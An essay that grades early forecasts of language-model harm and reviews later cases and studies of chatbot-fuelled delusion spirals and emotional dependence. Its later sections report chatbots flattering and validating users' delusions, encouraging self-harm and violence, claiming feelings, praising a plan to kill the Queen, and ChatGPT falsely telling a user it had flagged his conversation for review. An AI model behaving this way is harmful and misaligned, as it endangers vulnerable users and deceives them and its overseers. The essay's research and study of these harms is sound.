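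Weidinger and colleagues also wrote that people may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a person, because they don't fear its judgment. A company could use these confidences for surveillance or for "the creation of addictive applications". The addiction they described comes from something a company builds later with the information, and they did not suggest at this point that confiding in a chatbot could itself become a habit that is hard to break.

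They came closer when they compared chatbots with recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or game to offer a user next. Earlier research had found that video recommenders could lead to excessive use. The researchers reasoned that if developers trained chatbots to do well on the same measures, users might later feel that their time had not been well spent, and their well-being might fall. The comparison takes up one paragraph near the end of a discussion of privacy and manipulation. The researchers also conceded that "research on human interaction with powerful language agents is sparse".

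The third risk in this area is that language systems reinforce stereotypes, for example through voice assistants that are female and submissive by default. It is the only one of the three risks marked "observed".

Emotional dependence is graded "listed", in a mild form. Weidinger and colleagues described excessive use that lowers well-being and a user looking for a friend, but they did not describe a user becoming attached to a chatbot or withdrawing from other people. A strict auditor could argue for "mechanism only", because heavy use is different from attachment.

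The warning was also easy to miss. A guide at the front of the report recommends the overview table to readers who have only one minute. That table mentions misplaced trust and "psychological vulnerabilities", but not addiction or well-being.

Weidinger and colleagues discussed the ingredients of a delusion spiral mostly under misinformation. They wrote that false output can make people more confident in an unfounded opinion they already hold. They also wrote that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. They described well how misplaced trust grows, but the result they expected was a more polarized public or a user who follows wrong medical or legal advice.

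AI ethics researchers also explained why models produce false output. A model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence may be false. Their explanation did not include flattery, in which a model tells users what they hope to hear. The grade for delusion spirals is "mechanism only".

Homogenized writing counts as "listed" because one short paragraph says that widely used models could make public discourse more homogeneous. It appears under the heading of exclusionary norms, where the main worry is that minority perspectives will disappear. In another passage, the researchers observed that some stereotypes become visible only across many outputs. For example, a program might write many fantasy stories, each harmless, and never make the villain a woman. Homogenized writing is similarly hard to notice because there may be nothing wrong with any single text.

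### What the DeepMind list left out on purpose

Weidinger and colleagues explicitly excluded harm that occurs during training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. They also excluded models that combine language with images or robotics, and risks that would require superintelligence or abilities several years away. For some of those distant risks, they referred readers to AI-risk research, including the paper by Kenton and colleagues. They worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and said they had probably missed risks that only time would reveal.

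Their most important exclusion here is "risks that depend on specific applications". This is a little confusing because one of their six areas is about chatbots. They seem to have meant that they would discuss conversation in general but not particular products. That made it unclear whether companion chatbots were covered. The list mentions "companionship agents" as something language models might make possible, although Replika was already on the market.

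Weidinger and colleagues may also have overlooked flattery because they excluded distant abilities. Manipulation sounds like a skill for a future machine, even though simple flattery is not. Kenton and colleagues had covered flattery but not undue trust, and Weidinger and colleagues largely did the reverse. The two papers shared authors, so these were not separate groups unaware of each other's work.

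### The chatbot that agrees

Five months before the DeepMind list, researchers at Facebook and several universities published *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021). The paper distinguished three ways a chatbot built for small talk can do harm.

"Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI", a 2021 paper, described three ways a chatbot can cause harm. It can start the harm itself, which the paper called the instigator effect. The paper's example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after it produced offensive messages. A chatbot can also go along with something harmful that the user has said, which is the "yea-sayer" effect. When a tester told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo answered "Heck women" and added a sad face. The third is the impostor effect, in which a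 chatbot gives unsafe advice when the stakes are high. In one test, a person taking the painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks would be safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers who ran the test judged that this mistake could be fatal.

The yea-sayer effect is difficult to prevent because a reply such as "I agree with you!" may look harmless until one sees the statement it answers. Dinan and colleagues cited a chatbot whose developers had filtered its training text. It produced less offensive language of its own but still responded badly to abusive users. They argued that cleaner text may keep a chatbot from introducing offensive language itself, but that it has to recognize harmful statements to stop agreeing with them.

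They named the effect after ELIZA, an early chatbot that seemed to understand users because it repeated their own words back to them. Most of their discussion of the effect concerns sexism, racism and abuse, but in the part on unsafe advice they applied it to self-harm. Citing earlier work that Dinan had also led, they warned that a chatbot might agree with "user statements suggesting self-harm". They thought the danger could be greater because people are particularly open with chatbots about their mental health, and they knew of little research on the problem.

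This brief passage is more relevant to later events than anything else these ethics researchers wrote about misinformation. It describes a user who already has a dangerous idea and a chatbot that goes along with it, as GPT-4o later did with rash decisions. The patient in the GPT-3 test, by contrast, asked a question and got a terrible answer.

It still falls short of a delusion spiral. The remedies that Dinan and colleagues reviewed mostly work by detecting an unsafe message and replacing the chatbot's reply with a stock response. That could work for a slur or a mention of suicide. But if a man tells a chatbot that he has found a formula that will change physics, and the chatbot congratulates him, neither has said anything offensive. A filter would probably let them continue like this day after day. The grade is "mechanism only", although this text is closer to "listed" than the others are.

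In the DeepMind list, Weidinger and colleagues cited the yea-sayer effect only for chatbots that agree with a user's stereotypes, and did not connect it to self-harm. They discussed suicide separately, for instance when a model truthfully answers a question about methods instead of recommending a helpline. *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Sarkar, Gaur and colleagues, 2023), a survey of chatbots that offer emotional support, later repeated the self-harm warning.

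### A companion that says what people want to hear

Dinan and colleagues also wrote this group's best description of emotional dependence, although they listed "trust and relationships" among the topics outside their paper's scope. They noted only that people may form human-like relationships with chatbots and that these could do harm or good.

To illustrate a conflict between values, the researchers imagined a companion chatbot for lonely people. It would always be available, but its users might come to rely on it in an unhealthy way, lose interest in other people and become less tolerant of them when they got tired or impatient. The researchers then imagined a system that "always tells people what they most want to hear", even if this reinforced an addiction. They asked whether governments should regulate such a system like a drug or let users decide. They also pointed out that if a companion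 comforted millions of people and harmed a handful, ethical theories would disagree about whether it was acceptable.

This example covers both parts of the definition of emotional dependence and includes flattery as a possible cause. But Dinan and colleagues used it to illustrate a dilemma and did not estimate how likely it was or recommend a way to test for it, so its grade is "listed".

Dinan and colleagues noted that researchers usually judged these chatbots by how human or engaging they seemed, and complained that none of the usual measures took safety into account. They came close to recognizing that a companion people could not stop using would have scored very well on engagement, but they did not connect the two observations.

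| Early forecast | Delusion spirals | Emotional dependence | Homogenized writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 workshop summary, February 2021 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bender and colleagues, March 2021 | Mechanism only | Absent | Mechanism only |
| Dinan and colleagues, July 2021 | Mechanism only | Listed | Absent |
| Bommasani and colleagues (chapters on interaction, misuse and scale), August 2021 | Absent | Absent | Mechanism only |
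| Weidinger and colleagues, December 2021 | Mechanism only | Listed | Listed |

The ethics researchers anticipated homogenized writing better than the AI-risk researchers did, probably because they were already asking whose voices a model would drown out. Neither group made any of the three harms a priority.

One reason may be that ethics researchers looked for harm by comparing how models treated people of different races, genders, religions and languages. This method had uncovered a great deal of real harm, but Bender and colleagues recognized that an auditor has to know beforehand which social categories matter and will overlook people who fall outside them. No one audited how models treated people who were lonely or close to a psychotic episode.

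Their paper cites a finding that texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction unusually often, so a model that learns from such texts may speak of mentally ill people with contempt. That fear is reasonable, but it concerns what a model will tell others about them. Of these five texts, only the one by Dinan and colleagues considers what could happen if a chatbot talked to mentally ill people and agreed with them.

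## What did skeptics of language models expect before 2022?

Both groups of worriers assumed that enough people would use language models for the harm to matter. Skeptics were less sure. They argued that a language model only learns which words tend to follow which, so it doesn't understand what it writes and will make mistakes that nobody can foresee. People would either notice the mistakes and make little use of the model, or trust it and be harmed when it was wrong.

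### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) made the most careful version of the first half of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They defined meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is something a speaker might use it to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering $i$ from $e$. A language model's training text contains only expressions, however much text is added, so they argued that the model has no way to learn how $e$ relates to $i$.

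In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, A and B live alone on separate islands and write to each other by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, though it has never seen most of the things the words refer to. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because its purpose is mainly social and the messages only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus can't build one, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus can't help. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

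Bender and Koller treated the bear exchange as the important test, but the first two exchanges are more relevant to what happened later. In those, the octopus keeps A company and praises A's catapult, which it knows nothing about. A supplies all the meaning in the octopus's replies, because people who write English usually mean something by it. Bender and Koller also recalled that people had grown attached to the early chatbot ELIZA although they knew it was artificial. They concluded that researchers should be careful when testing machines for understanding, and did not ask what years of such company might do to A. The paper's grade is "mechanism only" for both emotional dependence and delusion spirals. The second grade is a little generous, since the catapult may be a good idea, in which case the octopus's praise does not encourage a false belief.

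Bender and Koller called what language models learn "very useful in applications", and accepted that a program might translate accurately without understanding either language. They also limited their argument to systems trained only to predict text. Approval training adds people's judgments about which answer did what they asked, and those judgments are some evidence of what they meant. So even if the argument is sound, it does not settle what ChatGPT could learn. The following year, in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender turned to the harm such models might do.

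### An actor playing a doctor

In August 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis looked for the failures this argument would lead one to expect. OpenAI had refused them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran 157 tests for them, and they published the results as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They presented some of the worst results in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit, and the bailiff shows him in.

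GPT-3 answered the juice question correctly when Marcus and Davis rewrote it as a multiple-choice question with a long introduction. Optimists might take this as a sign that the model had the knowledge all along. Marcus and Davis replied that a user can't know beforehand which wording will work, which is a good answer if the question is whether to rely on the model.

The tests can't show how often GPT-3 failed, because Marcus and Davis made them difficult on purpose and dropped questions that a game running on a version of GPT-3 had answered sensibly. GPT-3 also did well on questions that Marcus had earlier used to show GPT-2's weaknesses, so their verdict that "too little has changed" was too harsh.

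Marcus and Davis rightly warned of GPT-3 that "you can never really trust what it says". They quoted Summers-Stay, who compared it to an improv actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. Nobody should take medical advice from such an actor just because he is playing a doctor. Marcus and Davis foresaw fluent falsehoods and bad medical advice more than two years before ChatGPT.

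Summers-Stay used the improv actor to describe bluffing, so a reader in 2020 would have expected wrong answers rather than agreement. With hindsight, an auditor could mistake the comparison for a prediction of agreement, because improv actors usually accept whatever their partner proposes, much as a chatbot may play along with a user's cosmic mission. The grade is "absent" for all three harms.

### Brooks's calendar

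Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had worked in AI for four decades, made forecasts that are easier to check. In *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), he observed that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstrations. He gave dates for events in self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score himself every January until 2050.

Two of Brooks's predictions concern what became chatbots. He expected AI's "next big thing" to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and thought researchers had already published papers about it. He also predicted a conversational agent that would keep track of long-term context and not fall into recognizable patterns. He expected the first laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and public use in 2025. He thought people would adopt this agent quickly because they already had devices such as the Amazon Echo at home.

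Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counted language models as the next big thing but admitted he'd had "no idea it would be LLMs". He marked his prediction about a conversational agent as "too optimistic" because he thought language models still lacked a proper memory of past events. That grade is strict, since hundreds of millions of people were talking to ChatGPT by then. His latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), drops the long tables and leaves 19 predictions open, none dated before 2030.

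None of Brooks's AI predictions concerns what a conversational agent might do to the people who talk to it, so all of them are graded "absent." He was forecasting when things would arrive and never claimed to forecast harm. His prediction of when the public would get a machine worth talking to was off by only a few years, but he did not consider who would talk to it most.

### Does unreliable mean unused?

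Before 2022, these skeptics mostly wrote that people should not rely on language models, rather than predicting that people would not. Marcus and Davis even allowed that commercial uses might emerge. Bershidsky, who worked on automated news at Bloomberg, came closer to such a prediction in *Why Most AI Writing Can't Get Its Facts Straight*. About a year after GPT-3 appeared, he doubted that its approach would ever let machines take over most writing.

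Brooks made this prediction more plainly in January 2023, a year after the cutoff. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quotes him as saying that large language models "may find a niche" but that "their novelty will wear off" as people tried to build real systems with them. ChatGPT was only weeks old, and Brooks had seen many AI demonstrations lead to little. But his forecast was wrong, and there was already evidence against it. *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023) cites an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

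A model's lack of understanding would keep people from relying on it only if they noticed its mistakes and wanted accurate answers. But people often ask about a subject because they don't know it, so they are badly placed to catch an error. And a lonely person, or someone with a new theory of physics, may want company or praise more than accuracy, and the octopus could provide both without understanding anything.

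The skeptics' examples also made errors look accidental. Training a model on raters' approval tends to remove a mistake like the one about grape juice, which no rater would like, but it may leave one that flatters the user. It can therefore remove the errors that would have driven people away while leaving some that keep them coming back. None of the three texts graded here mentions this possibility.

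| Early forecast | Delusion spirals | Emotional dependence | Homogenized writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, January 2018 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bender and Koller, July 2020 | Mechanism only | Mechanism only | Absent |
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### Marcus's forecast of a death

The skeptics' most impressive forecast came too late to be graded. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Marcus wrote an entry for WIRED's list of predictions for 2023, which appeared that December. As he later restated it in *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, he predicted that the first death related to a chatbot, perhaps a suicide, would happen in 2023. He also expected that it would be hard to prove the chatbot had caused it.

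The Belgian newspaper La Libre reported such a death on 28 March 2023, in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*. A father of two in his thirties, who was very anxious about the climate, took his own life after talking for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a freely available alternative to GPT-3, and shared only its name with the ELIZA of the 1960s. His widow and his psychiatrist both believed he would still be alive without these conversations, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

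Marcus's forecast named an outcome and a year, which few forecasts in this field do. It was also more likely to come true than it may appear. Stover reports that more than 48,000 Americans died by suicide in 2021. At that rate, any group of 100 million people would lose about 14,000 to suicide in a year, whether or not they used chatbots, so some of those who died were likely to leave behind conversations with a chatbot. Marcus (2023) wrote that nobody could fully establish the cause and that the man had clearly been vulnerable already.

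Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* allegedly set off a wave of suicides in the eighteenth century, and a reader of Marcus's post asked what the chatbot Eliza had done that the novel had not. One answer is that a novel has the same words for every reader, while a chatbot responds to what each user writes. Belga News Agency reports that Eliza almost always followed the man's reasoning and seemed to push him deeper into his worries. When he told it about his suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him.

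Marcus attributed the danger to incompetence, writing that any competent professional might have recognized the immediate risk in the final conversation and urged the man to get care. This fairly describes the last exchange but leaves out much of the preceding six weeks. The widow said that Eliza had become her husband's confidante and was like a drug he couldn't live without. At one point he proposed to sacrifice himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity through AI. The case therefore has elements of emotional dependence and a delusion spiral, and a chatbot with better medical knowledge might still have gone along with him.

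Marcus foresaw part of this. He cited the intimacy people develop with chatbots as one reason to take the case seriously, and he expected more deaths, perhaps hundreds or thousands. But he ranked misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs as larger dangers. In December 2022 he had written an article about mass misinformation in Communications of the ACM, which described bad medical advice as something scammers might publish on fake websites to sell advertising.

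### The capability forecasts in late 2026

Skeptics' forecasts about what language models would be able to do have held up much less well than their warnings about trust. In January 2024 Brooks wrote that another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall sharply, might come soon (Hiltzik, 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*), but none has come in the almost three years since.

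At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that language models were still unreliable and that agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had not turned out to be reliable either. By late 2026, agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage about the state of AI at the end of 2027 (Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). One task in the bet is to convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and AI agents have now done this for some of the longest and most famous proofs in mathematics. Marcus's forecast that human-level general AI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 is still open.

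Models still make things up. In January 2026 Brooks pointed to lawyers whose briefs cited precedents that a model had invented. It is also still unclear whether models understand language in Bender and Koller's sense, because a model's success at a task does not by itself show how it succeeded.

GPT-J was far weaker than GPT-4o, but people came to harm while using each of them, so none of this settles who was right about harm. Weidinger and colleagues warned that people may come to rely on a model that is usually right. If they do, greater accuracy may even make delusion spirals harder to escape.

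## Did anyone foresee delusion spirals?

Delusion spirals often begin with ordinary requests. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, a New York accountant with no history of mental illness, was using ChatGPT for office work when he asked it about the theory that the world is a simulation. Dolan's *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT called him one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within, and promised that he could fly if he believed it completely. At the worst point, Torres talked to it for up to 16 hours a day. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, 2026).

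*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains such cases as a feedback loop. (A folie à deux is a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other.) The user suggests an idea, and the chatbot affirms it and often makes it grander, because training for approval has made agreement likely. The user comes back more confident and says so. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, which now contains the idea, the praise and the user's growing conviction, so its next reply tends to go further in the same direction.

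A friend would eventually object, or at least get tired, but the chatbot does neither. Someone who spends whole days with it also hears less from other people who might correct them. Even when someone does object, the user may take the objection to the chatbot. Transformer's *A roundup of AI psychosis stories* describes a man with a theory about faster-than-light travel who told ChatGPT that his mother thought he was spiraling. ChatGPT answered that he was "in a state of extreme awareness".

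Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this loop by having two copies of a small OpenAI model talk to each other, one playing a user with varying levels of paranoia and the other playing a chatbot. In 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that the text can escalate, but the experiment did not test effects on human beliefs.

*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that over about three weeks and 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, that he had found a formula of limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Brooks freed himself partly by consulting a second chatbot. When he realized what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for review by OpenAI's staff, which it could not do. He then wrote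 to OpenAI himself, and the support team sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalization settings. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole log, found that OpenAI already had programs that could detect the kind of excessive validation ChatGPT gave Brooks, but had not set them up to trigger any intervention.

### A perfect reasoner can spiral too

Chandra and colleagues tested gullibility as a possible explanation for cases like those of Torres and Allan Brooks. They simulated a user who always updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

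In one version of their example, she wonders whether vaccines are dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out 50% confident of that. In each round she voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The bot then looks at two facts from the day's news. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of favoring the truth and a 2/5 chance of favoring the false belief. An impartial bot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if neither fact supports it.

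If vaccines really were dangerous, a fact that seems to show danger would turn up with probability 3/5 instead of 2/5. Each such report therefore multiplies her odds on the false belief by 1.5:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{3/5}{2/5}$$

One report for danger raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Once the reports for danger outnumber the reports for safety by 12, she is more than 99% sure, the level at which Chandra and colleagues counted a catastrophic spiral.

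The next step is to ask what she hears just after she has voiced the false belief.

| Type of bot | Chance that the reply supports the false belief |
|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% |
| Sycophantic, but limited to true facts | 64% |
| Sycophantic and free to invent | 100% |

The middle figure is 64% because a flattering bot limited to true facts fails to support her false belief only when both facts favor the truth, which happens 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). When she voices the true belief, the same bot can support it 84% of the time. This advantage for the truth is why forcing the bot to be factual helps. But a few unlucky rounds at the start can tip her toward the false belief. She then voices it more often, and the bot keeps finding true facts that support it.

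Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With a bot that always flattered and could invent facts, half of the users reached 99% confidence in the false belief. Even a bot that flattered in only 10% of its replies did significantly worse than an impartial one, whether or not it could invent facts.

Warning the user helped more than one might expect, though again not completely. The warned user estimated how sycophantic the bot was as she went along. She could detect a bot that flattered her most of the time, but one that did so in 10 to 50% of its replies could still mislead her. For warned users, a bot that flattered with true facts was more dangerous than one that invented them, probably because a biased choice of facts is harder to detect. Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiraling for a while.

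The phrase "ideal Bayesian" is slightly overstated, because the unwarned user reasons perfectly but never questions the false assumption that the bot is impartial. The warned user is therefore the fairer test. Both users also get all their evidence from the bot, so the model describes people who are already cut off from outside correction and doesn't explain how they got there. The 50% starting point matters too, because a user who gave the false belief one chance in a thousand would need a surplus of 29 supporting reports instead of 12, and would seldom voice the belief in the first place. Still, the model makes it hard to argue that accurate chatbots and warning labels would be enough.

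### Inside the conversations

Real conversations are harder to get, since they belong to the users and the companies. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the logs of 19 people who had come to harm, and reached many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a Google model label the messages. When they checked 560 of the labels by hand, the model matched the human majority 77.9% of the time.

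Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or to what the user said in 37.5% of its messages. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories and nine involved AI sentience. Every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one log the chatbot encouraged this by claiming to have feelings or consciousness. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

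Moore and colleagues found some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. That count is broad, because it includes summarizing what the user has said, which a good therapist does too. There was also no comparison group of unharmed users, so we can't tell from the logs which of these behaviors are unusual. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they otherwise did. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked more and said so.

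The responses to people in crisis are damning without any comparison group. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged them or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and in 9.9% it encouraged or assisted them. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged these in a third of cases. (The paper also gives this figure as 17%, probably through confusion with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.)

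*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) turns the logs into a test for other models, using 589 passages from 18 of the users. At each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. A second model then judges whether the reply contains any of 16 behaviors. The test discards the reply and continues with the original transcript, so the model under test has no chance to steer the user in a better or worse direction.

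In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies in the relevant passages showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a delusion. Most of those replies came from GPT-4o, but when it answered the same messages again, the figure fell to 50.3%, mainly because the researchers had chosen particularly harmful passages. The 50.3% is therefore the fairer baseline for GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, which scored 15.6%. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 still scored about 70%.

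When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. But according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the British newspaper The Observer, doctoral researcher Luke Nicholls found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as a simulated user grew more delusional, while GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro kept validating the delusions. A simulated decline may be easier to recognize than a real one.

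### How many people?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the first group would be roughly 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each, with some overlap.

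These numbers include everyone who shows symptoms, whatever the cause, and any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal. The numbers are also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that its detection system produces false positives, and wrongly flagging one user in 2,000 would account for most of the 0.07%. The company has not disclosed how it defines or detects these cases, and The Observer reports that even the members of OpenAI's council on well-being do not know how it arrived at the figure for psychosis.

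OpenAI published the estimates when it announced an improved GPT-5. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, clinicians found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ about what a chatbot should say to a person in this state.

Hospital records give a far smaller number, although they measure something different. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarizes the largest clinical study so far, which Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center published in October 2026. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers identified 28 with psychosis linked to chatbot use, or 0.013%.

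*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT", and three raters then read the notes. They found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Besides the 28 cases, 17 patients had used chatbots without apparent harm, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. In the first group, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with no recorded chatbot use. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the first group and had been the object of the delusion in 21%. They rarely judged that it had set off new symptoms.

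The study probably missed cases, because its search could find only those in which a clinician had written about AI. The Observer interviewed Jim, a British sign-maker who had a psychotic episode after talking to Grok for hours at a time. Hospital staff let him keep using his devices, and no one connected his illness with the chatbot for months.

Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt patients sought care after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it seems, because the months after its release make up more than half of the study period, many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had probably begun to ask patients about them.

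### Would they have fallen ill anyway?

Some psychiatrists doubt that chatbots are making many people ill. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories, but it never came, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. On this view, someone who would once have believed the television was sending them messages now believes ChatGPT is.

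The usual reply is to point to patients who had never been ill before, but such cases don't rule out coincidence. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. Nobody has such a history before a first episode. Many illnesses of the schizophrenia type begin to emerge in adolescence and early adulthood, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, so some people in their twenties will fall ill for the first time while using a chatbot just by chance.

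Allan Brooks was 47, his delusion grew out of one traceable conversation, and it ended within weeks, when he got a second opinion. His case suggests that a chatbot can sometimes lead someone into a delusion they would not otherwise have had that month, though one case can't show how common this is.

The objection is also weaker than it sounds, because it mostly concerns who becomes ill, not how ill they become. Julia Sheffield, who worked on the Vanderbilt study, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are looking for answers to what they are starting to experience. Some of them probably turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and then get worse because it agrees with them. If a man stops his medication on a chatbot's advice, the chatbot has harmed him even if he was going to have a psychotic episode anyway.

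There is fairly good evidence that chatbots worsen delusions, but the evidence that they cause delusions in otherwise healthy people is a small number of cases. None of these studies compares similar people who do and don't use chatbots, so it is unclear whether chatbots have increased the total number of psychotic episodes.

### What OpenAI had not tested

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a company with many safety tests could miss this harm. The update added training on users' thumbs-up clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and it then withdrew the update. The company later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

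The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A click on a single reply records only whether the user liked it, so this feedback misses harm that appears weeks later, such as loss of sleep.

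OpenAI also wrote that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year earlier. That may be true, but DeepMind's December 2021 list had already described a hypothetical anxious user who comes to a chatbot for therapy or friendship.

The GPT-4o update gets more blame than it deserves for delusion spirals in general. It was live for less than a week, while Allan Brooks's spiral lasted about three weeks, and Torres had begun using ChatGPT months before the update. The ordinary version of GPT-4o stayed available, with interruptions, until OpenAI retired it in February 2026. By April 2026, The Observer counted 12 ongoing lawsuits over harm linked to the model.

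### Weizenbaum, Windsor Castle and a Danish psychiatrist

The earliest apparent warning came in 1976 from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. He had found some users very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He wrote that even very short contact with a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine.

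Strictly speaking, Weizenbaum's remark is not an early forecast, because ELIZA was not a language model. If it were, "mechanism only" would be a fair rating. A reader in 1976 would have understood him to mean a false belief that the program was a person or understood what people told it, and the 19 harmed users in the logs all made roughly that mistake. The remark would not be a direct hit, even though he was talking about "quite normal people". He wrote of "extremely short exposures", whereas a delusion spiral takes a long exchange, and he did not describe a program that strengthens whatever its user already believes.

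A case that resembles a delusion spiral occurred just before the cutoff. Document Journal (2023) reports that Jaswant Singh Chail joined the companion app Replika on 2 December 2021 and created a chatbot girlfriend called Sarai. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, the chatbot said it was "impressed", and it called his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II "very wise". They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and police arrested him before he hurt anyone.

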